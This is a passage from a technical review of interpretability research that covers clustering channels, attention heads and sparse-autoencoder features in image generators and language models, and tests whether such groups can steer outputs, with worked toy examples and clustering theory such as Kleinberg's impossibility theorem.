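The sharper conflict is with Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*. They zeroed only the one or two channels with truly massive activations, in a single block. The images kept their objects, colours and layout but lost fine detail in places such as eyes and hair. Zeroing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. The damaged images beat the originals 46% and 51% of the time on two automatic scores of how well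 an image matches its prompt, but only 3% and 8% of the time on two automatic scores of visual quality. Those quality scores predict how much people will like an image and don't measure detail directly, so the evidence that the loss is specifically one of detail comes mainly from looking at the images.

They also found that the size of the massive channel in Stable Diffusion 3 stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew as denoising progressed. They concluded that these channels regulate detail and have little to do with the prompt. However, an average over the whole image can stay constant while the pattern within the image changes.

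The two disruption tests can't settle the disagreement, because one changed a channel or two in a single block and the other changed up to $k$ channels in every block at every step. Transport is more informative. If a channel has the same large constant in the source and the target, copying it transfers only the differences between the two images. This avoids the main weakness of zeroing, which removes the constant as well.

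On that test, the results partly support Gan and colleagues. When Turri and colleagues copied only a few top channels, the image stayed close to the target, and the source came through only when they copied hundreds. The very largest channels therefore seem to transfer little content by themselves. But the Qwen-Image results suggest that a larger group of high-ranking channels carries content that random channels don't. One could test this directly by copying only channels 154 and 1446 in FLUX.1-dev, then only the next ten by rank, using the same mask both times.

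The detail view has also produced a control of its own. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, run the later part of the network twice at each step, once normally and once with the massive channels weakened, and push the prediction away from the weakened version:

$$\hat{D} = D + w\,(D - D_{\text{weak}}).$$

Here $D$ is the normal prediction, $D_{\text{weak}}$ is the one with less detail, and $w$ sets the strength. In Stable Diffusion 3, this raised a human preference score from 21.8 to 28.7. Weakening random channels instead raised it only to 23.4, so the choice of channels matters. Users can also restrict the effect to tokens they mark, which sharpens one region and leaves the rest largely unchanged. "More detail" is a property people can name. The method finds the channels without labels, by comparing their size with the median, and again involves no clustering.

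In the same paper, Gan and colleagues soften the outlier view, now reporting that the massive channels have structured maps across the image. Rescaling those maps and adding them back improved point matching slightly, from 64.4% to 64.7%.

### Attention heads and other masks

Researchers have also intervened on attention heads, the units that perform attention in parallel within a layer. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) uses a search called HeadHunter, which selects heads over several rounds by how well they serve a chosen goal, such as a visual style. Guidance through some single heads alone reliably imposed a style trait, but the images were of low quality. The style became much more pronounced from the second round on, with more heads in the set. This resembles the GAN results in which one channel could affect an attribute but a group worked better. But the search starts with a goal,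 so it doesn't discover what the heads do in the way clustering is supposed to.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) groups attention heads by where their attention goes. Silencing even a small fraction of the heads that mostly connect image tokens to one another broke the picture into incoherent patches. Silencing heads chosen by a different attention-based ranking reduced quality gradually but left the object recognisable. Attention patterns can therefore separate heads with different effects without labels, as a useful grouping should. These results don't show that the groups can be used to steer an image, since silencing the heads only damaged it.

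As an alternative to the k-means mask, *Inject Where It Matters* (2026) runs the model on the same noisy image with two prompts, one for the original picture and one for the desired edit. For each image token, it averages the squared difference between the two hidden states over all channels. The tokens that differ most keep the features for the new prompt, and the rest receive features from the original. For an edit from "a cat on a red sofa" to "a cat on a blue sofa", this mask should cover the sofa, whereas a split into subject and background would probably select the cat.

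## Clustering learned features instead of raw units

Most of the experiments so far grouped raw channels, or looked for raw channels that corresponded to a group of positions. Both approaches work best when each channel represents one feature. Many channels seem to represent several, which would explain why switching off the neurons for one concept in Stable Diffusion could also weaken others. A network can represent more features than it has channels by using a different combination of channel values for each feature. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as only a few features are active at once.

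Here are three invented features that share two channels.

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Night | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Ablating channel 2 leaves grass and night with the same values, (−0.5, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish them. Ablating channel 1 affects all three features. No grouping of the two channels can isolate grass. Clustering the rows of the table would be better, but a researcher sees only the activations, which are sums of rows. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to estimate the rows from the activations.

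### Learning a dictionary

An SAE takes the vector $x$ of all channel values at one image position or one token. Its encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $z$ of feature activations, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of dictionary elements, one for each feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the training objective as

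$$\min_{E,D} \sum_x \left[\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0\right], \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(Ex).$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary elements. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is $\lambda$ times the number of active features. Gradient descent can't reduce this number directly because it changes in jumps, so training uses a smoother penalty.

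In the toy example, the encoder and decoder can both use the three rows of the table. If only grass is active, the channels hold (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder takes the dot product of these values with each row, which gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, correctly showing that only grass is active. If dog and grass are both active, the encoder picks the right two features but gives each half its strength. Trained SAEs also make errors, and their dictionaries don't capture all of the activity.

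### Layout first, style later

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This model predates the diffusion transformers of the last section, and its network shrinks the image grid and then enlarges it. The SAEs learned to reconstruct the update that one block adds to the hidden state at each position. Because features change during denoising, the researchers trained one SAE each for the start, middle and end of the 50 steps.

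Each SAE had 5,120 features for 1,280 channels. Its encoder kept only the $k$ strongest features at a position and set the rest to zero, with $k$ equal to 10 or 20. This fixes the number of active features without a penalty, but some features may never make the top $k$ and so never learn anything. The loss therefore has a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}.$$

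Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\hat{e}$ is an estimate of the remaining error made using only features that have been inactive for a long time. In the network's middle block, where the interventions took place, the SAEs trained on prompted generation explained 50% to 63% of the variance.

To find out what the features represented, Tinaz and colleagues generated images for 40,000 prompts and ran networks on them that tag, detect and outline objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the intersection over union (IoU) between the feature's thresholded activation map and the object's mask was above 0.5. They then grouped the features by name, so every feature with "dog" among its names went into the dog group. This is closer to GAN Dissection than to clustering, because the labels determine the groups.

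To move an object into one quarter of the image, they changed the block's update $\Delta_{ij}$ at each position:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta_{ij} \sum_{c \in C} f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter,} \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c \in C} f_c & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

$C$ is the group of features, $f_c$ is the dictionary element of feature $c$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is a strength that depends on the total feature activity at the position. The paper presents this as equivalent to setting the features to a chosen value inside the quarter and to zero outside it. That isn't quite right, because removing a feature with activation 3 would require subtracting $3f_c$, not $f_c$. Editing the update directly has the advantage of keeping what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

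To edit style, they added a single feature at every position. A layout edit succeeded if the object's centre ended up in the requested quarter, and a style edit succeeded if the image's CLIP similarity to the target concept increased. For the style edits, the last column gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.

| Stage of denoising | Layout edits that succeeded | Style edits that succeeded | Visible change from style edit |
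|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style. These figures follow its detailed results.)

The layout would be right 25% of the time by chance, so only the early edits work well. Even at the first step, before the model's output showed anything recognisable, the features predicted where objects would appear with a mean IoU of about 0.26. But Tinaz and colleagues used a strength setting of 4,000 for early layout edits and 400 for middle ones, so the edits differed in strength as well as timing. A stronger edit might not have helped in the middle stage, since the weaker one already distorted the image without moving the object.

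The standard for style is lower because any increase in similarity counts as a success, so a random change to the image might succeed about half the time. The middle-stage result is still convincing because 93% is far above that and the visible change was smaller than in the early stage.

### Several features in one place

SAEs don't produce one feature per object. Tinaz and colleagues found that several features often fire in the same region. In one image, several covered the food in a bowl, and they suggest that one might represent food and another roundness. Other features were active over the whole image, or always in the same corner regardless of what was there.

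Someone who wants to move the food therefore still needs a group of features. Choosing the group by location would repeat a problem of influence maps, which can't separate hair colour from curls. Choosing it by object name has a similar problem, because a feature for roundness can also be named "food" if its map overlaps the food often enough. The layout experiment changed all the features with the object's name together, so it didn't test whether one would have been enough. One feature was enough for style edits, with the cartoon, beach and painting features succeeding in 94%, 96% and 88% of middle-stage edits.

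### Clustering the directions of features

Engels and colleagues clustered dictionary elements without labels in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They argue for clustering because some features need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which are arranged around a circle.

An SAE could describe every point on a circle with a few elements, but the sparsity penalty discourages this because several would have to be active at once. The SAE can reduce the penalty by learning many elements spread around the circle, so that only one or two near a given point have to be active. Clustering then has to group these elements to recover the whole circle.

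For Mistral, the method linked each element to the two others with the highest cosine similarity, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated every set of elements connected by a chain of links as a cluster. Chains matter because elements on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. If seven elements are evenly spaced, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, enough to keep their links, while the most distant pairs have −0.90. k-means would tend to cut such a ring into arcs. But with only five elements, neighbours have a similarity of 0.31, and every link would disappear. (Real elements for weekdays also have a common component, which makes them more similar than this.)

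For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering. It starts from a table $S$ of similarities between all pairs of items and looks for lists of numbers $v$, with one number per item, that make

$$\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

small. Similar items must then get similar numbers. The lists must have a fixed length and be at right angles to one another, and only one of them can give every item the same number. The algorithm uses each item's numbers as its new coordinates and runs k-means on them. Suppose items 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do items 3 and 4, and all other pairs have 0.1. The best list apart from the constant one is then proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the two pairs. In GPT-2, the items were about 25,000 dictionary elements, the similarity depended on the angle between them, and K was 1,000.

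To see what a cluster represents, the method reconstructs activations using only the elements in that cluster and plots the result. In GPT-2, three clusters arranged the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. Mistral also had circles for days and months.

A cluster can also contain separate features that point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues designed two tests for features that need two dimensions. The first rotates the axes to make the two coordinates as independent as possible, then measures how much information they still share. Latitude and longitude would share little, while the coordinates of a circle share a lot at any rotation. The second checks whether many of the points lie in a thin straight band, which would suggest features that are active at different times. On a score combining both tests, the clusters for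 days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

But people had already picked out those three by looking through about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters. In Mistral, they looked at about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly needed two dimensions. The weekday cluster remained under moderate changes to the similarity threshold. At low thresholds everything merged into one cluster, and at high ones every element formed its own cluster.

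### Changing Monday into Thursday

To test the circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B, another language model, answered 29. They then changed the starting day inside the model. Let $W$ reduce the hidden state $x$ at the day's token to its five main dimensions, and let $P$ map those five onto a circle, on which the researchers assign each day an angle. To insert the day $\alpha'$, they replaced the hidden state with

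$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\left(\text{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\right),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average over all prompts and $P^+$ maps back from the circle to the five dimensions. (The published formula leaves out the $PW$ before $\bar{x}$, but the subtraction makes no sense without it.) The new state has the chosen position on the circle and average values for everything else.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the entire hidden state from a prompt with the other day, and usually better than copying the five main dimensions. Position on the circle is therefore nearly enough to determine which day the model treats the question as being about.

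These circles came from labelled prompts, but Engels and colleagues also tested the plane that clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative result means the model preferred the new answer. The clustered plane reached −2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1 for the new answer, while a circle fitted directly to that layer reached −2.58. When they used both on layer 6 without refitting, the clustered plane scored −2.32 and the directly fitted circle 0.029. The clustered plane therefore worked in both layers, although the researchers still needed labels to match angles to days. The baselines don't include a random plane or a single dictionary element, so the test doesn't show how much the group adds.

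### Between Monday and Tuesday

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether one can move gradually around the circle of days of the week. In three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, it found that the days behave more like seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found some support for gradual movement in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday.

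Researchers drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the hidden state along it in equal steps. In an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather moved it by similar amounts.

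They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction outside the circle, moved it by one to two hours. Clustering had found where to change the day, but the space between days is not useful for setting the time.

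The shape of a group can also mislead people about how a model calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle, but it doesn't add by moving around it. It computes 8 + 6 = 14 with a general mechanism for addition and then converts 14 to February. Engels and colleagues call the circles the fundamental unit of computation in such tasks, but replacing the starting day would change the answer under either method, so it doesn't show which one the model uses.

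### Grouping features that fire together

Dictionary elements can belong together without pointing in similar directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that the similarity of direction used in the weekday study may not be enough to find curved structures. They found that SAEs often spread such a structure over many features, some specific to one part and others active across much of it. This would explain why steering with one feature is often unreliable, since adding a single feature moves the activation in a straight line off the curve.

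They look instead at which features are active at the same time. An Ising model, borrowed from physics, gives each combination of active features a probability:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, $h_i$ reflects how often it is active, and $J_{ij}$ is positive for features that tend to be active together and negative for features that tend not to be. Negative values also help identify groups, because features for Monday and Thursday may never be active on the same token even though both represent days of the week. On artificial data with known curved structures, grouping features by $J_{ij}$ recovered the correct groups.

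*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses only positive links but connects features across layers. The experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with public SAEs of 16,384 features per layer. The method builds a graph for each prompt.

1. At every layer, keep the features that are among the five strongest at any token.
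2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their activations over the prompt's tokens exceeds 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, because they tend to be too general.
4. Treat each set of features connected by a chain of links as a component.

Prompts are short, so a correlation of 0.9 is easier to reach than it sounds. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. In a six-token prompt, if one feature has activation 9 only on "China" and another has 9 on "China" and 5 on the next token, their correlation is 0.85, so the graph doesn't link them. The graph therefore largely groups features that respond to the same words in the prompt.

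The title calls these components modules, but nobody tested them against the strict definition that Besserve and colleagues gave for GANs.

### Steering with a component

A prompt about the capital of China activates components for China and for capitals. Deng and colleagues set the features in the China component to zero and amplified those in the Nigeria component. The edit counted as a success if the model answered "Abuja". They could also replace the relation, for example making the model answer a question about a capital with a language, or replace both the country and the relation at once. The test prompts were worded differently from those used to find the components.

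| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Facts about countries, one feature each | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong, and the groups beat single features in every column. The edits were also specific, since ablating country components left accuracy on other country questions at 100% and reduced translation accuracy to 93%. Verb components were less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy to 63–73% on all three tasks. When the researchers amplified the component for "sink" and asked for a past tense, the model answered "sought" or "slid", so the component may represent words that start with s.

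The comparison with single features is somewhat biased towards the groups. Deng and colleagues hand-picked country components whose removal changed the answer in a sensible way, but chose single features by how much their removal changed the output, whether or not the change made sense. Intervening on a group also changes more features across more layers, so some of the groups' advantage may come from the larger intervention.

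They don't compare the components with random groups, though a random group would rarely produce "Abuja", since success requires one particular answer. A better control would use an equal number of features from outside the component that are also active on the word "China". If those worked equally well, the correlation graph would add little beyond finding the right word. The success rate also depends on the type of dictionary. When the team repeated the translation test with transcoders, a related type trained to approximate part of a layer's computation, about 27% of edits succeeded.

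The groups would be hard to find by reading descriptions of their features. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a feature whose automatic description mentioned Spain, and some components for "beautiful" had features described as about Scotland.

### Groups that exist for one prompt

All these methods assume that a group found in some examples will be useful in others. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, object that clustering over a whole dataset can hide structure specific to one prompt. For instance, two features might work closely together on one ambiguous question but be almost uncorrelated over a million sentences.

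They therefore start from a single prompt and cluster the model's possible continuations, rather than its hidden units or features. For 300 ambiguous questions, they sampled 500 answers each from the language model Qwen3-8B and described each answer with two vectors. One represented the answer's meaning. The other listed how much each transcoder feature active on the prompt contributed to the answer, estimated by multiplying the feature's activation by the effect of a small change in it. Two answers can mean the same thing but depend on different features.

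The clustering minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = H(C) + \beta_e D^{(e)} + \beta_a D^{(a)}.$$

$D^{(e)}$ and $D^{(a)}$ measure how much answers in the same cluster differ in meaning and in feature contributions. $H(C)$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which discourages unnecessary clusters. The algorithm splits and removes clusters as it runs, so the user doesn't set K, but larger values of $\beta_e$ and $\beta_a$ lead to more clusters.

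In 94% of settings, this gave a lower weighted total of the two differences than k-means on either description alone. The result is modest because the method directly minimizes this total (along with the entropy), while each k-means run uses only one of the two descriptions. Cho and colleagues also report that steering along a cluster's typical feature contributions can change how strongly the model favours that cluster's answers. The comparisons use continuations of the same prompts, so they don't test the objection to clustering over a whole dataset.

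The verb results give it some support. For countries and translation, steering still worked well when Deng and colleagues kept only the features that a component shared across several prompts. For verbs, they got the best results from components specific to each combination of verb and task. Chong and colleagues had found something similar in face generators, where different hairstyles used different channels. In such cases, a researcher has to find the group again for each new prompt or image, so the group is much less convenient as a control.

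## What the choice of method changes, and how clusters are tested

Eight of the main clustering experiments compare as follows.

| Study | Items | Descriptor | Algorithm | K and how researchers chose it | Intervention | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besserve and colleagues | Channels | Influence map, made binary | NMF | 3, by hand, with a consistency check | Hybridization | Faces combining one person's features with another's hair |
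| Broad and colleagues | Channels | 10 numbers that a classifier computes from activation maps | k-means | 3 to 5 per layer, in advance | Filters such as ablation and multiplication | Ablating one cluster removed the eyes; ablating the rest of its layer kept them |
| Collins and colleagues | Positions | Values of all channels | Spherical k-means | By eye | Copying style parameters | Eye and mouth edits to 50,000 faces changed mostly those regions |
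| Oldfield and colleagues (PandA) | Positions, with graded weights | Values of all channels | Factorization | 8 parts in the main face test | Adding an appearance to a part | Less change outside the target than five rivals |
| Xu and colleagues (KLiSH) | Positions | Channel values from several layers | k-means, then merging | User picks a stage of the merging | None on the original generator | Agreement with segmentation labels, which doesn't measure control |
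| Turri and colleagues | Image tokens | The 12 channels with the largest averages | k-means | 2, for subject and background | Copying channels inside the mask | Scores 0.4 to 4.5 points higher than with random masks |
| Engels and colleagues | Dictionary elements | Direction | Spectral clustering, or chains of links | 1,000 in GPT-2; a result of the threshold in Mistral | Changing the weekday in a clustered plane | Odds of about 7 to 1 for the new answer |
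| Deng and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder features | Activations over a prompt's tokens | Links between correlated features | A result of the threshold | Ablating one component and amplifying another | 96% of country replacements worked, against 83% with single features |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the methods, because each study measured something different on a different model. None of the eight studies compared two descriptors on the same generator with the same intervention, and only Turri and colleagues tried random channels or random masks. Anyone choosing a method therefore has to rely partly on each method's assumptions.

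### The same channels in different groups

The descriptor can matter more than the algorithm. In the earlier k-means example, channels A and B were active in the top row of a 2×2 grid and C and D in the bottom row, so k-means returned {A, B} and {C, D}. Now suppose someone replaces each channel's values in turn, records which pixels change, and gets the following influence maps, which are invented for this example.

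| Channel | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A and C both change the left side of the image, and B and D both change the right side. The squared distance is 3 between A and C and 111 between A and B, so k-means now returns {A, C} and {B, D}. Channel A is active across the whole top row, but its effect can still be on the left if later layers spread it downwards and suppress it on the right.

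The total squared distance $J$ is 3 for both groupings, each measured on its own descriptor, so the quality of the fit can't be used to choose between them. Switching algorithms doesn't help either, because spherical k-means, NMF and spectral clustering would all pair A with B on the activation maps and A with C on the influence maps.

The difference appears when someone ablates a cluster. Ablating {A, B} to change the top of the image would change nearly every pixel, because A affects the left and B the right. Ablating {A, C} would mostly change the left side. Influence maps are the better descriptor here for local edits, though they record where the image changes but not how.

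### What each algorithm assumes

Besides cutting up long, thin groups, k-means can go wrong when one group varies much more than another. Suppose that one number describes each of eight channels. Six channels, at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, affect hair, and two, both at 13, affect glasses. The correct grouping gives $J$ = 70. Moving the channels at 8 and 10 into the glasses group gives 38, so k-means, which minimizes $J$, favors the wrong grouping. K-means can easily merge a small group with part of a large, varied one next to it, which may be one reason clusters of face positions often missed glasses and hats.

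Spherical k-means compares only the proportions between values, so it cannot separate features that differ only in strength, such as a slightly open mouth and a wide-open mouth that use the same channels in the same proportions.

NMF models every item as a sum of parts that never cancel out, so it needs descriptors without negative numbers. Raw activations often contain negative numbers. Taking absolute values removes them, but then a channel that brightens a region looks the same as one that darkens it. NMF can also misplace channels when a group has no pixels that it alone affects, as with the mouth and the face shape.

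Spectral clustering assumes strong links within groups and weak links between them. It works well for groups shaped like rings or long strips, but a few strong links between two groups can make them hard to separate, and a handful of nearly isolated items can look like an excellent cluster. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) reports that some networks whose training penalized large weights had small sets of neurons with almost no connection to the rest. The clustering got a nearly perfect score because of those neurons, and the score had little to do with most of the network. The researchers retrained those networks until the problem disappeared.

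### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) defines a clustering function as any rule that takes the distances between items and divides the items into groups. It proves that no such function can have all three of the following properties that people expect of clustering.

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
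- Richness: for every possible way of dividing the items, some set of distances makes the function return it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within the groups and stretching distances between them leaves the groups unchanged.

No clustering function can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. By richness, the function puts all the items into one group under some set of distances $d$ and divides them under another set $d'$. Multiplying $d'$ by a small enough positive number makes every distance smaller than its counterpart in $d$. Scale invariance requires the function to still divide the items under these new distances. But compared with $d$, the new distances have only shrunk within a single group, so consistency requires the function to keep the items together.

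Any two of the properties are compatible, as *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) notes. Consider an algorithm that starts with every item alone and keeps merging the two groups whose nearest members are closest. It lacks only richness if it stops at K groups, only scale invariance if it stops when the remaining gaps exceed a fixed distance, and only consistency if it stops when the gaps exceed a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

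Most of the experiments on generators set K in advance and so gave up richness, since an algorithm with K = 3 never returns four groups. Giving up richness is reasonable, and *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012) does so explicitly. It requires only that every division into K groups be possible, and it keeps the other two properties.

k-means lacks consistency as well. Take eight items at squared distance 1 from one another and a ninth at squared distance 1.5 from each of them. With K = 2, the best grouping leaves the ninth item alone, at $J$ = 3.5. Now pull the eight into two tight bunches of four without changing any other distance. The old grouping has $J$ = 2, but separating the two bunches and adding the ninth item to one of them gives 1.2, so the best answer changes.

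That is hard to call a mistake, because the eight items now contain two obvious groups. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, describe consistency as the most disputed of the three properties for this reason. They avoid the conflict by returning nested groups, so that the eight items can form one group that contains the two smaller ones. They prove that versions of all three properties for nested groups can hold together, along with the requirement that the order of the items doesn't affect the result.

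Nested groups suit images well, since a face contains eyes and a mouth, but not every hierarchical method meets the conditions. Kuroda and colleagues prove that Ward's method, which Kafri and colleagues used on StyleGAN2, does not meet them, even in a version that can merge more than two groups at once.

Uncountably many methods meet the conditions, and they can disagree. But any finite number of them will all find the groups that are far enough from everything else. So when several algorithms find the same group of channels, that group is probably well separated, but it may not mean anything to a person.

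The theorem explains why this field has no default algorithm. It concerns functions that receive only distances, so it doesn't imply that clusters are arbitrary or useless as controls. Researchers who study a generator can also change a group of units and look at the output, which Kleinberg's properties don't cover.

### Units that belong in several groups

Most of these methods put every item into exactly one group, which can't be fully right for a unit that represents several features.

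Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split such units before interpreting them. Their method looks at where a unit's activation comes from.

1. Collect the image positions or tokens that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each one, multiply the activation of every unit in the previous layer by the weight of its connection. The resulting vector lists how much each earlier unit contributed.
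3. Scale these vectors to length 1 and cluster them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, leaves ambiguous items out and doesn't need K in advance.
4. Replace the unit with one subunit per cluster. Each subunit gets the connections that matter mainly for its cluster, and all of them share the rest equally.

Suppose a unit receives input from three earlier units through weights of 2, 2 and 1. The earlier units have activations of (3, 0, 1) for a dog and (0, 3, 1) for an ocean. The unit's activation is 7 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two. The contributions are (6, 0, 1) for the dog and (0, 6, 1) for the ocean, which are easy to separate. The dog subunit has weights of (2, 0, 0.5) and the ocean subunit has weights of (0, 2, 0.5).

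The subunits still add up to 7 for either image, so the split doesn't change the network's output. Ablating the dog subunit lowers the total for the ocean image only from 7 to 6.5, whereas ablating the original unit would have lowered it to 0.

In one test on DINOv2, the recognition network, clustering split 673 of the 768 units in a layer into subunits. The algorithm may also split a single concept, so not all 673 units necessarily had several meanings, but two scores suggest that the subunits were easier to interpret. The average similarity of the images that most activated a unit rose from 36.2 to 64.9 out of 100. The average correlation between a unit's activity and the single concept that best predicted it rose from about 0.10 to 0.34, which still leaves most of the activity unexplained.

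When Bağcı and colleagues split each unit's weights at random instead of by clustering, all three of their measures of meaning were much worse, so having more units doesn't explain the gain. When they still clustered the contributions but used k-means instead of HDBSCAN, two measures fell and the correlation with a single concept improved slightly.

Clustering raw activations instead of contributions made a larger difference. The similarity score went up, but the correlation with a single concept was far lower with both algorithms. This is some evidence from a real network that the descriptor can matter more than the algorithm. The comparison isn't clean, because these variants also built the new features differently, and the similarity score is biased towards features that come from the activations it measures.

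They also tested control by trying to remove one object from the image descriptions written by LLaVA-OneVision while keeping the others. The score was the share of target objects removed times the share of other objects kept. DUNE's best score was 38.9 out of 100, equivalent to removing about 62% of the target objects and keeping about 62% of the others. Across several rates of removal, DUNE kept more of the other objects than interventions on the original units or on four kinds of sparse autoencoder. The researchers found the right subunits by asking the model questions such as whether the image contained a cake, so they needed a name for the concept.

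DUNE splits units but doesn't group them, so if two units each have a dog subunit, nothing links those subunits. Clustering the subunits of a whole layer would be a natural next step, and it would let one channel contribute to several groups. Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on vision networks and small language models, not image generators. It also covers only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, so it would need to be extended to handle the 3×3 convolutions in StyleGAN.

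### Why a stable clustering can be meaningless

Researchers often check a clustering by repeating it on different samples, but a clustering can stay the same across samples and still have the wrong number of groups. Suppose channels form three tight bunches of equal size, at 0, 3 and 10 on a line, and someone runs k-means with K = 2. Every run produces the same two groups because it merges the bunches at 0 and 3.

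If the middle bunch moves to 5, merging it with either neighbour fits equally well. Small differences between samples then determine which merge is chosen, so the clustering at K = 2 becomes unstable even though there are still three bunches.

Clustering can also be stable on data without any groups. If points fill a strip twice as long as it is wide, k-means with K = 2 will always cut it across the middle. In a square, a vertical and a horizontal cut are equally good, so the result varies. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) shows that, with enough data, stability depends on whether the quantity the algorithm minimizes has a single best solution, which may have nothing to do with the right number of clusters.

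The high label consistency that Besserve and colleagues found with three clusters is therefore a sign that one three-way division fits clearly better than the others. The drop in consistency at four clusters could simply mean that several four-way divisions fit about equally well.

In the DUNE experiments, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, gave identical results in three runs. But the images that most activated its features had an average similarity of only 33.0, compared with 36.2 for the original units. Results from the Matryoshka SAE, a type of sparse autoencoder, matched only 51% between runs, but its features scored 52.1 on the same similarity measure.

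An unstable clustering can still be useful. An artist who finds a group that controls smiles can save the list of channels and never run the algorithm again. Instability is a bigger problem for someone who claims that the groups describe how the network is organized.

### Comparing clusters with chance

Filan and colleagues asked whether trained networks fall into groups more than chance would predict. They treated each neuron or channel as a point in a graph and linked units in neighbouring layers by the size of the weight between them. Spectral clustering divided the graph into 12 groups, and they scored the result by the normalized cut:

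$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its units' total link weights. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's link weight that leaves the group. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a link of weight 1, as do units 3 and 4, and all other links have weight 0.1. Grouping the strong pairs gives an n-cut of 0.33, or a share of 17%. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives 1.83, or 92%.

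For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the mixture of strong and weak weights but destroys their arrangement. Each of the six large image classifiers they tested divided into groups better than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

The differences were small, though. In VGG-16, 65% of the average group's link weight went to units outside the group, compared with 68% in the shuffled copies. In ResNet-50, the figures were 34.4% and 34.9%. Groups can therefore be far from separate even when the result is very unlikely to arise by chance. Smaller networks gave mixed results, and some convolutional ones were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies.

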